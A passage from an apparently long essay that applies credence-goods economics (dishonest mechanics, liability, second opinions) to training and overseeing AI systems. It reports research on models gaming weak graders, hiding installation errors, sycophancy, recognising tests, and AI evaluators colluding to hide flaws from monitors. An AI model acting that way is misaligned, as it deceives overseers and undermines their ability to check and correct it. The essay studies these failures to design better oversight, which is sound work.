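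The selfish mechanic now earns about 3.1 by recommending a gasket every time, compared with 2.4 from honest repairs, so he stops being honest. One customer in four gets a useless gasket, whereas nobody did when owners knew that the mechanic was selfish. With these numbers, he switches once the chance of an honest mechanic exceeds one in three. Above that point, the harm shrinks as honest mechanics become more common, since fewer customers meet a selfish one.

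Liu (2006) found a related effect under liability without verifiability in *Credence Goods Markets with Conscientious and Selfish Experts*. Her conscientious expert wants to make a profit but also cares enough about solving the customer's problem to fix a serious one for free. An expert may turn a customer away, and the customer may refuse an offer.

The effect appears only if a serious problem costs more to fix than the average problem costs the owner. Suppose minor and serious problems are equally likely. A minor one costs 2 to fix and costs the owner 4 if nobody repairs it, while a serious one costs 8 to fix and costs her 10 if nobody does, so her average loss is 7. A selfish mechanic who promised to fix anything for 7 would turn away every serious problem. In equilibrium, he posts prices of 4 and 10 instead, and owners accept the higher price only one time in four, so three-quarters of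 serious problems go unrepaired. Their refusals keep him honest, because charging 4 for a minor problem brings a sure profit of 2, while charging 10 for it brings a profit of 8 one time in four, which also averages 2.

If one mechanic in five is conscientious, the most profitable equilibrium is for conscientious and selfish mechanics alike to charge 5 for any repair. Owners agree to pay 5 because the offer might come from a conscientious mechanic who has found a serious problem. Conscientious mechanics fix everything, taking a loss on serious problems. Selfish mechanics now accept only minor jobs, so four in five serious problems go unrepaired, up from three in four. If only one mechanic in ten is conscientious, nine in ten serious problems go unrepaired.

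In this example, conscientious mechanics make things worse only if they are between about 9% and 25% of the total. Selfish mechanics keep their two prices if there are fewer, and the conscientious ones repair enough cars to outweigh the harm if there are more. In the version published in 2011, Liu also found that conscientious experts can lead to more fraud when experts compete. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that her definition of overcharging is unusual. It covers a selfish mechanic who charges 5 for a repair worth 4 to the owner, even though he charges everyone the same price.

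### When diagnosis takes effort

In the standard model, the mechanic learns what is wrong without effort. In reality, he may need an hour to find out, and the owner may be unable to tell whether he spent it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer left this problem out of their 2006 model because they considered it less specific to credence goods.

Equal mark-ups work considerably less well when diagnosis is costly. At prices of 3 and 7, a mechanic earns 1 whichever repair he does, so he has no reason to lie about what he found. But he also has no reason to diagnose the car carefully, and if doing so costs him 0.5, he can save that amount by guessing.

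Liability gives him a better reason to diagnose the car, because he pays for his mistakes. Suppose he charges 5 for any repair and has to fit a cooler for free if a gasket fails. If he replaces the gasket first and waits to see whether the car comes back, he spends 2, plus another 6 half the time, for an average of 5. Making the right repair the first time costs him 4 on average, so he will diagnose the car if the diagnosis costs him less than 1.

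However, he ignores what a wrong guess costs the owner. If a diagnosis costs him 1.5, he will guess, because guessing costs him 5 on average and diagnosing costs 5.5. But if a second visit costs the owner 2, guessing costs the two of them 6 on average, more than the 5.5 with a diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Bester and Dahm that includes this kind of delay and in which only the buyer sees whether a cheap treatment worked. In that model, when the best outcome requires a costly diagnosis, no contract with a single expert achieves it. Separating diagnosis from treatment solves the problem.

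A mechanic who does make the effort also has to recover its cost. In a later model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, the price of the cheap treatment has to cover the diagnosis. A customer who learns that she needs only a gasket can then buy it for less from a discounter that offers no advice. To prevent this, experts sometimes undertreat customers on purpose, so that customers can't be sure the recommended treatment is the one they need.

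## How far the model applies to training AI systems

During training, an AI system is in much the same position as a mechanic whose customers can't judge his repairs. The overseer's reward works like a price because it determines which services the system learns to supply.

| Market for repairs | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Overseer |
| Mechanic | AI system |
| Price | Reward |
| Undertreatment | A shallow answer to a hard question |
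| Overtreatment | Needless length or work |
| Overcharging | A claim to have made checks that never happened |

Suppose a baker asks an AI system whether she can deduct the cost of a delivery van from her taxes. An answer that gives the general rule but misses an exception that applies to her is undertreatment. Ten pages on tax law are overtreatment if two sentences were enough. If the system says it consulted this year's tax code but never opened it, that is overcharging, because it may earn a reward for work it didn't do.

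Training also has a rough counterpart to the mechanic's costs, because a good answer is often harder to produce than one that merely looks good. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a programming task that a system has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the grader. If both kinds of success earn the same reward, trying to trick the grader has five times the expected reward.

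### Training on approval

In an invented example, overseers reward the answers they approve of, and a system can answer questions in two styles. Its thorough answers are correct 90% of the time, but overseers approve only 70% of them because they are full of caveats. Its polished, shallow answers are correct 50% of the time, and overseers approve 80% of them.

At first, the system gives thorough answers four times in five. Shallow answers get more approval on average, so training gradually makes them more common.

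| Share of thorough answers | Approved | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 10% | 79% | 54% |
| 0% | 80% | 50% |

A developer who tracks only approval sees steady improvement, while the share of correct answers falls from 82% to 50%.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately produced this pattern. Researchers trained a language model on tasks such as writing a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words, and used a weaker model as the judge. The judge was bad at counting, so the trained model learned tricks such as writing "(12)" after a sentence that wasn't 12 words long. Its accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger one. Experiments with human judges have found a similar effect.

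*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how human feedback can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right. If the people comparing answers favor agreement, the reward model learns their bias, and training then amplifies it.

### Equal mark-ups as a rule for setting rewards

A garage with equal mark-ups has no reason to lie because it earns the same profit on every repair. The corresponding rule in training is that a dishonest or careless answer should never receive a higher reward than an honest, careful one.

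In the approval example, the developer could achieve this by checking some answers properly and deducting one point, the value of one approval, for each error she finds. If she checks one answer in four, she deducts an average of 0.025 points from thorough answers and 0.125 from shallow ones. Both styles then earn 0.675, and training favors neither. Even a small penalty for length would tip the system back toward shallow answers, so she should check more than one in four. But this works only if she can find the errors.

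Bluffing is a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined worked this way.

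"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer loses four points. A system that is 50% sure would lose 1.5 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.5. At exactly 80%, answering and abstaining both average zero. This gives a stronger incentive for honesty than equal mark-ups do. Equal mark-ups leave the mechanic indifferent whatever he finds, while under this scoring the honest choice is strictly better on average except at the threshold.

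Rewarding models for admitting ignorance seems to work in practice. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. However, the grader has to know the right answers, so the developer has to hope that the model will also admit ignorance on questions nobody can check.

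OpenAI tested a method in which the system, after giving its answer, writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward depends only on how honest the confession is, so a system that cheated keeps whatever reward its answer earned even if it admits cheating. In the word-count experiment, the same weak model judged the confessions, yet they became more accurate as the answers got worse. By the end, the system admitted nearly all its failures. Across a set of tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the chance that the system broke its instructions and didn't confess averaged 4.4%.

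Barak and colleagues think training systems to confess works because the truth is easier to support than a lie. Even if a false confession fools the judge half the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more often than that. A system that cheated can show exactly what it did, which is easier to verify than a claim that nothing went wrong.

The argument is weaker for failures the judge wouldn't notice. To reject a false claim that all went well, the judge has to find the fault in the original answer, which is the problem confessions were meant to avoid. A system that could predict which faults the judge would miss might get as much reward by not confessing them. Confessions also leave out mistakes the system doesn't recognize, which accounted for most of the failures to confess in OpenAI's tests.

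### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a mathematical theory of training with judges who see only part of a system's behavior. In this theory, a judge forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the behavior by its expected value under that belief. Given enough comparisons, standard RLHF then maximizes how good the behavior looks to the judge rather than how good it is.

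Let *A* be the average apparent value of the system's behavior and *T* its average true value. Let *O* be the average amount by which the judge overrates the behavior, counting zero whenever she doesn't overrate it, and let *U* be the average amount by which she underrates it, counted the same way. Then

*A* − *T* = *O* − *U*.

Suppose training replaces the truly best behavior with a different one that looks best. *A* rises and *T* falls, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, so the judge overrates the system more, underrates it less, or both.

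Lang and colleagues call the first failure **deceptive inflation**. The system gets better ratings, and the judge overrates it more than she would overrate the best behavior. In the second failure, **overjustification**, the system corrects the judge's underestimate of its work but does the work less well.

The approval example can involve both overrating and underrating. Suppose that out of 100 thorough answers, judges reject 20 correct ones and approve no wrong ones. Out of 100 shallow answers, they approve 30 wrong ones and reject no correct ones. Switching to shallow answers then increases overrating and eliminates underrating, while correctness falls by 40 points.

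Lang and colleagues illustrate the failures with an AI system that installs software while a user reads the log. If an installation fails and the system hides the error message, the user can't tell whether the installation failed or the system never tried it. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she rates a log with no message above one that shows an error, and the system learns to hide errors. But some successful installations also normally leave no message. A user who is too suspicious takes a missing message as a sign that the system skipped the installation, so she rewards long logs that she would rather not read.

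In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who helped develop the theory, compares the two failures to a child doing chores. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch is inflating his parents' opinion of his work. A child who keeps carrying the broom past his parents while they are trying to watch television is overjustifying it. The second child resembles the mechanic who does a needless tune-up to look honest, since in both cases the display burdens the person it is meant to impress as well as the one performing it.

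A developer who knows how the judge forms her beliefs can try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simple simulations. Standard RLHF found the best behavior in none of them, and a version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth because her ratings can't show how much she minds the system hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the system was set to hide them.

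Describing everything a judge might believe about a complex task is impractical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead considers her beliefs about relevant features of the AI's behavior, and proposes using large pretrained AI models to represent them. Her feedback is guaranteed to reveal what she values only if the representation includes her actual beliefs.

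Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that hand-written belief models don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They trained a second AI system, a monitor, to read the complete record of an agent's work and point out deception. A verifier checks each accusation before the agent loses any reward. They proved that the agent will be honest if the expected penalty exceeds what it could gain from the evaluator's mistakes and the verifier's errors are small enough. In experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception more than the best existing alternative, even when the monitor was less capable than the agent. But the method, like verifiability in the market for repairs, can't always expose needless work.

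### How an AI system differs from a mechanic

The overseer's greatest advantage over a car owner is that she sets the reward. She doesn't have to wait for competition to produce prices that give mechanics no reason to cheat, and she can change the reward whenever she finds that it favors bad work. But she can reward only what she or her tools can detect. And just as a car owner may not know a mechanic's costs, she may not know how much easier it is for the system to fake a result than to achieve it.

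The mechanic in the standard model wants money, while an AI system may not want reward. This difference offers little protection during training. Emmons stresses that deceptive inflation requires no intent, because a system can learn by trial and error to hide its errors if doing so earns better ratings.

An AI system could also have worse motives than greed. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a decision-maker who doesn't know whether an AI wants to help or harm her. Suppose a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient it works for is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The AI examines a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how many in each group the treatment would work for.

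In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and the AI reports this, for an average gain of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total of 40%, so the decision-maker can't detect the lie. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. If she considers just these two cases, she should consult the AI only if she thinks it is more than 60% likely to be helpful.

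Equal mark-ups wouldn't restrain an AI whose goal was to do harm. Fudenberg and Liang suggest limiting the information an AI receives. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can distinguish only a group containing 1% of patients, a harmful AI can cause at most 1% of patients to get a treatment they don't need. The limit also reduces how much good a helpful AI can do.

An overseer can ask an AI system the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Even someone who didn't know the right date could tell from the disagreement that the system was guessing. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, comparing answers doesn't catch an error that the system makes consistently. Unlike a mechanic's brain, a model's internal activity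 can also be inspected, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it contains signals of whether the model's answers are accurate.

Poor memory also makes secret testing more effective. Fudenberg and Liang describe a model by Chen and colleagues in which an AI with imperfect recall can't tell tests from real tasks. With enough tests, the overseer achieves the best possible outcome, because a misaligned system either eventually misbehaves during a test or behaves well to avoid being caught. This only works if the system can't recognize the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of current models that recognize them.

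Training can change what an AI system pursues, whereas a customer can change what a mechanic earns but has little influence over what he cares about. Training could help the overseer by making honesty a stable habit, but it could also make the system more like the selfish expert of the standard model.

Højmark and colleagues found signs of the second effect in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewarded finishing a task, and the second a grader that rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs after training on the first set and 24% after training on the second. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its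 honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This increase appeared on some of the coding and alignment tasks, though its size varied.

A system that seeks reward behaves exactly like an honest one whenever honesty earns the most reward. The overseer therefore can't tell the two apart by watching them on tasks she grades well, but they may behave differently on tasks she can't grade.

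### Liability for the system and its maker

In the repair model, a liable mechanic has to fix the leak at his own expense. An AI system has no money to lose, so the closest equivalent is a penalty in training when it fails to solve the problem. But somebody has to discover the failure first. The car owner sees that her car still leaks, but the baker may never find out that she claimed the wrong deduction.

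The system's maker does have money to lose. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) analyzes two competing AI companies that can each offer a reliable system or a cheaper, faster one. A company can truthfully certify that its system is reliable, but only some users understand the certificate.

For example, suppose reliability is worth $10 to each user and costs the company $4 per user, and the delay it adds costs each user $1. Switching a user to the reliable system creates a net gain of $5. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, users will pay on average only $2 extra, which is $3 for reliability minus $1 for the delay. That is less than the $4 cost, so neither company offers the reliable system. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of outcome a quality trap.

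Liability can remove the trap even if users can't judge quality. If the less reliable system causes $6 more harm per user and its maker must pay for half, its cost advantage falls from $4 to $1. The reliable system can then be profitable if it isn't too expensive to develop. This assumes that a court can identify harm that users often can't.

Liability could also fall on the professional who uses the system. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who can check an AI's advice at a cost. Making the doctor liable gives her the right incentive to check, while making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest in accuracy, which customers can't observe. In the model, holding the doctor liable is better only when her checking is essential, so developer liability may become the better choice as AI improves. Greater accuracy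 can also do harm, because it may lead doctors to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

Many AI products involve more than two parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, and that current rules often place it on someone else. For example, a human supervisor who approves the last step may be liable for an error caused by the design of the system's memory.

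In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers an AI provider that sells access to competing firms, which bear the costs of accidents. The provider can charge more for a safer system but doesn't capture the whole benefit, so it may invest too little in safety. Making the provider liable leads to similar results. Minimum standards increase investment, but strict ones may drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

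A promise of compensation also protects customers only to the extent that they can prove a failure. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calculates in *Three Ceilings* (2026) that the promised payment must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. For a loss of $100,000 and an 85% chance of proof, this is about $118,000. If the customer relies on an AI reviewer that shares the blind spots behind 40% of the failures, the chance of proof falls to 51% and the payment rises to about $196,000. The provider may not have that much money, and courts in some countries won't enforce payments far above the actual loss. The problem largely disappears where a computer can check the work conclusively, as with a formal proof.

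Insurance could help providers pay claims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) proposes it for AI legal advice, with premiums based on the provider's record so that more accurate providers pay less. Bauer reports, however, that some insurers excluded generative AI from their policies in January 2026. Even with insurance, a client who never learns that the advice was wrong won't file a claim, so her loss won't affect the provider's premium.

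## The theory of second opinions and of separating diagnosis from treatment

Liability and insurance help only if somebody notices that the work was bad. A buyer who can't judge the work herself can have one expert diagnose what she needs and another supply it, or she can ask a second expert whether the first was right. Economists have studied both arrangements, and some methods for overseeing AI systems have the same structure.

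### An adviser who doesn't sell the cure

Darby and Karni discussed separating diagnosis from treatment in the article that introduced credence goods. A mechanic gains from recommending an unnecessary cooler only if he also sells it. An inspector who charges a flat fee to examine the car and sells no parts earns the same whatever he recommends.

Separating diagnosis from repair removes the reason for a false diagnosis, but it doesn't make the mechanic honest. A mechanic who reads "new cooler" on the inspector's note could still fit a gasket and bill for a cooler, so the owner has to be able to see which repair she got.

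Separating diagnosis from treatment gives up economies of scope, the savings from having one person do both jobs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer tie the value of separation to the size of these savings. They are small for drugs, because a pharmacist can fill a prescription without examining the patient again. They can be large for surgery, because a surgeon who has opened up a patient to find the problem can often fix it on the spot, while a separate surgeon would have to operate again. Car repair is closer to surgery, since a mechanic may have to take the engine apart to find the fault.

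Suppose, as before, that a gasket costs the garage 2, a cooler costs it 6, and half the cars need only a gasket. If the garage's prices make coolers more profitable than gaskets, the garage fits a cooler in every car. This wastes 4 on half the cars, or 2 per car on average, so a separate inspector is worth having if he adds less than 2 to the cost of each visit.

Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, warned that separating diagnosis from treatment raises the new problem of how to motivate the person who makes the diagnosis. A flat fee removes an inspector's reason to lie but gives him no reason to look carefully.

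### Paying an inspector whose effort nobody sees

Bester and Dahm (2018) showed in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* that separating diagnosis from treatment can solve this problem too. In their model, a careful diagnosis takes effort, and nobody else can see whether the expert made one. The owner can see which part he fitted, but only she knows whether a gasket stopped the leak. If she reports that it failed, she gets a cooler on a second visit.

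Suppose a working car is worth 10 to the owner, and the delay halves the value of everything on the second visit, including costs. Fitting a cooler in every car yields a gain of 4 per car. Trying a gasket first also yields 4 on average, since the gain is 8 if it works and nothing if it fails. A correct diagnosis raises the average gain to 6 before counting its own cost, so it is worth making if it costs less than 2.

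A single mechanic won't always diagnose the car. The best contract for him charges 6 for a cooler and 3.5 for a gasket, with a free cooler later if the gasket fails. He breaks even whether he fits a cooler in every car or tries a gasket in every car. If he diagnoses each car correctly, he earns 1.5 on minor leaks and nothing on serious ones, or 0.75 on average. He will therefore diagnose cars only if diagnosis costs him less than 0.75 per car.

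If owners paid him less when a gasket failed, every owner would say that hers had failed, because saying so would lower her bill and the free cooler would do her no harm.

With two experts, the owner can punish the inspector for a mistake without saving any money herself:

| What happens | Inspector gets | Mechanic gets | Owner pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector recommends a cooler | 4 | 6 | 10 |
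| Inspector recommends a gasket, and the owner reports success | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Inspector recommends a gasket, and the owner reports failure | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An inspector who recommends the same repair to everyone earns 4 on average, whichever repair he picks. One who diagnoses each car earns 6 minus the cost of the diagnosis, so he diagnoses whenever it costs less than 2, which is exactly when diagnosis is worthwhile. The owner pays 10 in every case and has no reason to lie. Cutting all the inspector's payments by the same amount would give the owner a share of the gain without changing his incentives.

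Bester and Dahm proved that such payments exist however large the loss from delay is, even if careful diagnoses are sometimes wrong. They also found that one expert is enough when diagnosis is cheap, so Balafoutas and Kerschbamer overstate the result when they summarize it as a single expert failing whenever a costly diagnosis is best. In this example, a single expert fails only if the diagnosis costs between 0.75 and 2.

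The result depends on the two experts not colluding. Suppose a diagnosis costs 1.5. If both experts do as they should, they earn 4.5 between them. If they secretly agree to recommend a gasket every time and skip the diagnosis, they still collect 10 and spend only 3.5 on average, leaving 6.5 to share. Half the owners then have to come back. Bester and Dahm assume that the experts can't make side payments, and say that otherwise the two would behave like a single expert.

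The mechanic also makes his largest profit when a gasket fails, which would give him a reason to fit it badly if he could. The model rules this out by assuming that a gasket always stops a minor leak. The scheme also works only if the owner notices when her car still leaks. If a user never discovers a hidden flaw in a program, she can't report it, and the inspector's pay can't depend on it.

In *Information acquisition, referral, and organization*, Grassi and Ma (2016) studied two experts who can refer clients to each other for a fee and must make an effort to learn which of them is better suited to the job. Only one makes the effort, and the outcome is inefficient. If the two join in an organization where whoever refers a client bears the other's costs, referrals become efficient, but the expert who receives the client slacks off because they don't bear their own costs.

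### How far second opinions keep experts honest

A car owner can take her car to another garage instead of hiring an inspector. Wolinsky showed that customers can discipline experts by seeking several opinions, and that this is more likely to work when visits and diagnoses are cheap. When they are expensive, reputation is more likely to discipline experts.

But Liu and Moriya point out that complete honesty is impossible in Wolinsky's model if a second opinion costs anything. If every mechanic were honest, nobody would pay for a second opinion, and then any mechanic could cheat safely.

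Suppose garages must fix the leak but owners can't see which part the mechanic fitted. The going rate is 6 for a gasket and 10 for a cooler. A mechanic who fits a gasket earns 4 if he bills honestly and 8 if he bills for a cooler, so overcharging pays only if owners accept the higher price more than half the time. A second visit costs the owner 0.6, and she accepts whatever the second mechanic says.

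If mechanics overcharge on a quarter of minor leaks, one in five owners who are quoted 10 has only a minor leak. A second mechanic would tell such an owner the truth three times in four. For an owner quoted 10, a second opinion therefore has a 15% chance of saving 4. It is worth 0.6 on average, which is exactly what it costs, so some owners seek one and others don't. If four in seven owners go elsewhere when their first mechanic quotes 10, mechanics gain nothing by overcharging more or less often.

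The same 15% chance arises if mechanics overcharge on 60% of minor leaks. More owners then have reason to be suspicious, but the second mechanic is less likely to be honest. The market can also settle where mechanics overcharge on every minor leak, which makes a second opinion useless because the next mechanic would say the same thing. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Sülzle and Wambach with these three kinds of outcome.

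Cheaper second opinions therefore don't always reduce fraud. If the cost of a visit falls from 0.6 to about 0.53, the lower rate of overcharging falls from 25% to 20%, but the higher rate rises from 60% to 67%.

Liu and Moriya found that experts can stay honest when customers shop around for other reasons. Customers who care about a mechanic's manner or location may visit several garages until they find one they like, and discover overcharging by accident. Websites that match customers with experts can weaken this check. By screening out poor matches, they make customers happier with the first expert they meet, so customers stop looking and experts can cheat more safely.

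Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, considers a buyer who faces a single expert but can check his recommendation herself, for instance with an AI tool that serves as a "digital second opinion". Some cheating has to persist here too, or she would have no reason to check. She does best when checking has a moderate cost, because the expert then has to cut the price of the expensive treatment to make checking worthwhile for her, and she keeps the discount. If checking is free, she will check at any price she might accept, so he offers no discount and takes the whole gain. Competition would probably weaken this effect, since the expert in Kim's model has no rivals to undercut him.

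The prospect of a second opinion can also make the first one worse. In four experiments reported in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew if they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank if they knew it was good and easy to get.

Experts may also respond strategically. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Alger and Salanié in which experts recommend the expensive treatment to everyone, to keep customers from learning that they need only the cheap one and buying it elsewhere for less. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studies a trick that Wolinsky's model rules out. A dishonest mechanic fits a gasket when the car needs a cooler. When the repair fails, the owner returns to him because that is easier than finding another mechanic, and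 he sells her the cooler. Letting experts see a customer's earlier diagnoses can reduce this kind of undertreatment.

### When the second expert also has to work

*Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) studies experts who must make an effort to find out what is wrong, unlike the second mechanic so far, who knew as soon as he looked. In the model, there are so many possible services that a guess is never right. All the services cost the same, so an expert who knows which one is needed has no reason to lie. The buyer can't see whether an expert made the effort, but she can collect opinions until two match, which happens only if both experts did the work.

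If all experts worked hard, a buyer would accept the first recommendation to avoid another visit. Experts who expected this would stop working hard. At best, then, some experts work hard and others don't, and buyers sometimes check a recommendation with a second expert before accepting it.

Price competition further weakens an expert's incentive to diagnose carefully. His reward for a careful diagnosis is the profit on the service he hopes to sell next. If that profit is 4 and a careful diagnosis wins the sale half the time, he will spend up to 2 on the diagnosis. If competition cuts the profit to 2, he will spend only up to 1. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that price controls can improve the outcome.

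Separating diagnosis from treatment doesn't restore efficiency in their model, although it does in Bester and Dahm's. One important difference is that Bester and Dahm's inspector earns less when the buyer reports a failure. Without some payment that depends on the result, a separate inspector can have as little incentive to diagnose carefully as a mechanic who also does the repairs.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

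If the second opinion contradicts the first, the buyer has to decide whom to believe. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- whether other experts agree
- what people who assess experts think of them, as shown for example by their credentials
- whether they have interests or biases that could distort their advice
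- how often they have been right before

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that these criteria fail when novices most need them, because applying them takes expertise. A well-prepared debater can sound more convincing than a real expert. Agreement among experts means less if they copied one another, but scientists routinely and properly rely on each other's work, and only someone who knows the field can say how much reliance is too much. A novice who looks at credentials must decide whether to trust whoever awarded them, and each side can accuse the other of having a financial motive.

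A track record of good results doesn't show that the work was needed, just as brakes that work well after a repair may not have needed it. Levy adds that comparing a mechanic's advice with what other mechanics tell the owner's friends wouldn't establish whether the repair was needed, since the friends may drive differently.

Levy concludes that people can use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but not to work out from scratch whom to trust. His main examples are long public disputes, such as the one over climate change, in which dishonest participants work hard to look credible. A car owner has an easier task because she can choose a second mechanic who doesn't know the first, hasn't heard his diagnosis and won't be doing the repair. Someone overseeing AI systems has even more control, since she can influence how the reviewers are trained and test them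 on work whose flaws she already knows.

### How much a second reviewer adds

The value of another reviewer depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a flaw with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss a flaw is

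*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of flaws. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Correlation | Flaws that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that the first missed, although he misses only 20% of flaws overall.

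Adding more reviewers may not help much if they tend to miss the same flaws. For example, reviewers' misses could have a correlation of 0.5 because one flaw in nine is invisible to all of them and each independently misses 10% of the rest. Each reviewer would then miss 20% of all flaws, and ten reviewers together would still miss about 11%. If their misses were fully independent, ten reviewers with the same 20% miss rate would together miss about one flaw in ten million.

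Agreement is also less informative when errors are correlated. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, two matching recommendations prove that both experts did the diagnostic work, because two guesses never match. Two copies of an AI model might make the same wrong guess, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

The simplest AI counterpart of a second opinion is a critic, a model that reads another model's work and points out flaws to a human judge. To train one, a developer can insert bugs into working programs and reward the critic for each one it finds, as well as for other flaws that the judge confirms. This assumes that the judge can recognize a flaw once the critic points it out, even if she would have missed it on her own. She often can if the flaw is a bug she can reproduce by running the program, but less often if it is a weak step in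 a long legal argument.

A critic that earns a point for every flaw the judge accepts has the same incentive as a mechanic who earns more from bigger repairs. If the judge accepts 30% of invented flaws, inventing one earns 0.3 points on average. To remove this incentive, the developer has to deduct more than 0.43 points for each flaw the judge rejects. The monitor that Li and colleagues trained to detect deception is such a critic, and a verifier checks its accusations.

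In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. The two are often copies of the same model. The judge picks a winner, and each side loses whatever reward the other gains.

Suppose two models debate in front of a judge whether a concert hall's ticket program is secure. One says it is, and the other replies that an outsider could read customers' card details through the refund page. The first insists that the page checks who is asking, and the second points to the line where that check should be but is missing. The judge can examine that line, even though she could never have examined the whole program.

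Debate assumes that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, and that the judge can settle the small question the argument ends on. Levy's objection to judging experts by their arguments also applies, because the more persuasive side may be wrong. Matching debaters of equal skill helps only if the one arguing for the truth then has an advantage. If the debaters are copies of the same model, they may both overlook a flaw, and then neither will mention it.

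An evaluator trained and rewarded separately from the producer is like an inspector who sells no parts. Its verdicts determine the producer's reward. The evaluator's own reward depends on whether those verdicts match a more expensive check, such as an expert's audit, on a sample of the work. This arrangement assumes that the expensive check is reliable and the sample is representative. Economies of scope from combining the two roles are probably smaller than in surgery, because the developer can easily give the evaluator a complete log of the producer's work. Even with separate training rewards, a company that sells both the producer and the evaluator may profit when the evaluator is lenient.

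All three designs also assume that the AI systems don't collude. Bester and Dahm's experts would need a side payment to make collusion worthwhile for both, but two AI systems with the same goal might cover for each other without one. A debater loses reward by letting a false claim pass, as does a critic by hiding a flaw, but this discourages collusion only if they want reward. An evaluator loses nothing by hiding a flaw that the expensive check wouldn't reveal. The developer can plant flaws and penalize the evaluator for passing them, but a colluding evaluator that could tell the planted flaws from the producer's would report only the planted ones.

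## Laboratory markets with human experts and buyers

The standard model assumes that experts care only about profit and that buyers can predict an expert's behavior from the prices. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying people to play both roles in a laboratory, where they can change only one rule of the market to measure its effect.

### Sixteen versions of one market

Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, with 936 students. They used the same costs and values as in the leaking-car example, so half the buyers needed the expensive treatment. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. Each session lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned €14 on average.

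The researchers tested every combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In the versions with reputation, a buyer could recognize sellers she had dealt with before, but she couldn't see how they had treated anyone else. With competition, she could choose among four sellers. Without competition, the computer paired her with one seller each round, and she could only accept his prices or stay out.

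In the table, efficiency is how much more people earned than they would have by staying out of the market, as a share of the most they could have gained from trade. Undertreatment is a percentage of serious problems, and overtreatment and overcharging are percentages of minor ones.

| Safeguard | Market | Trade | Efficiency | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Over-charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
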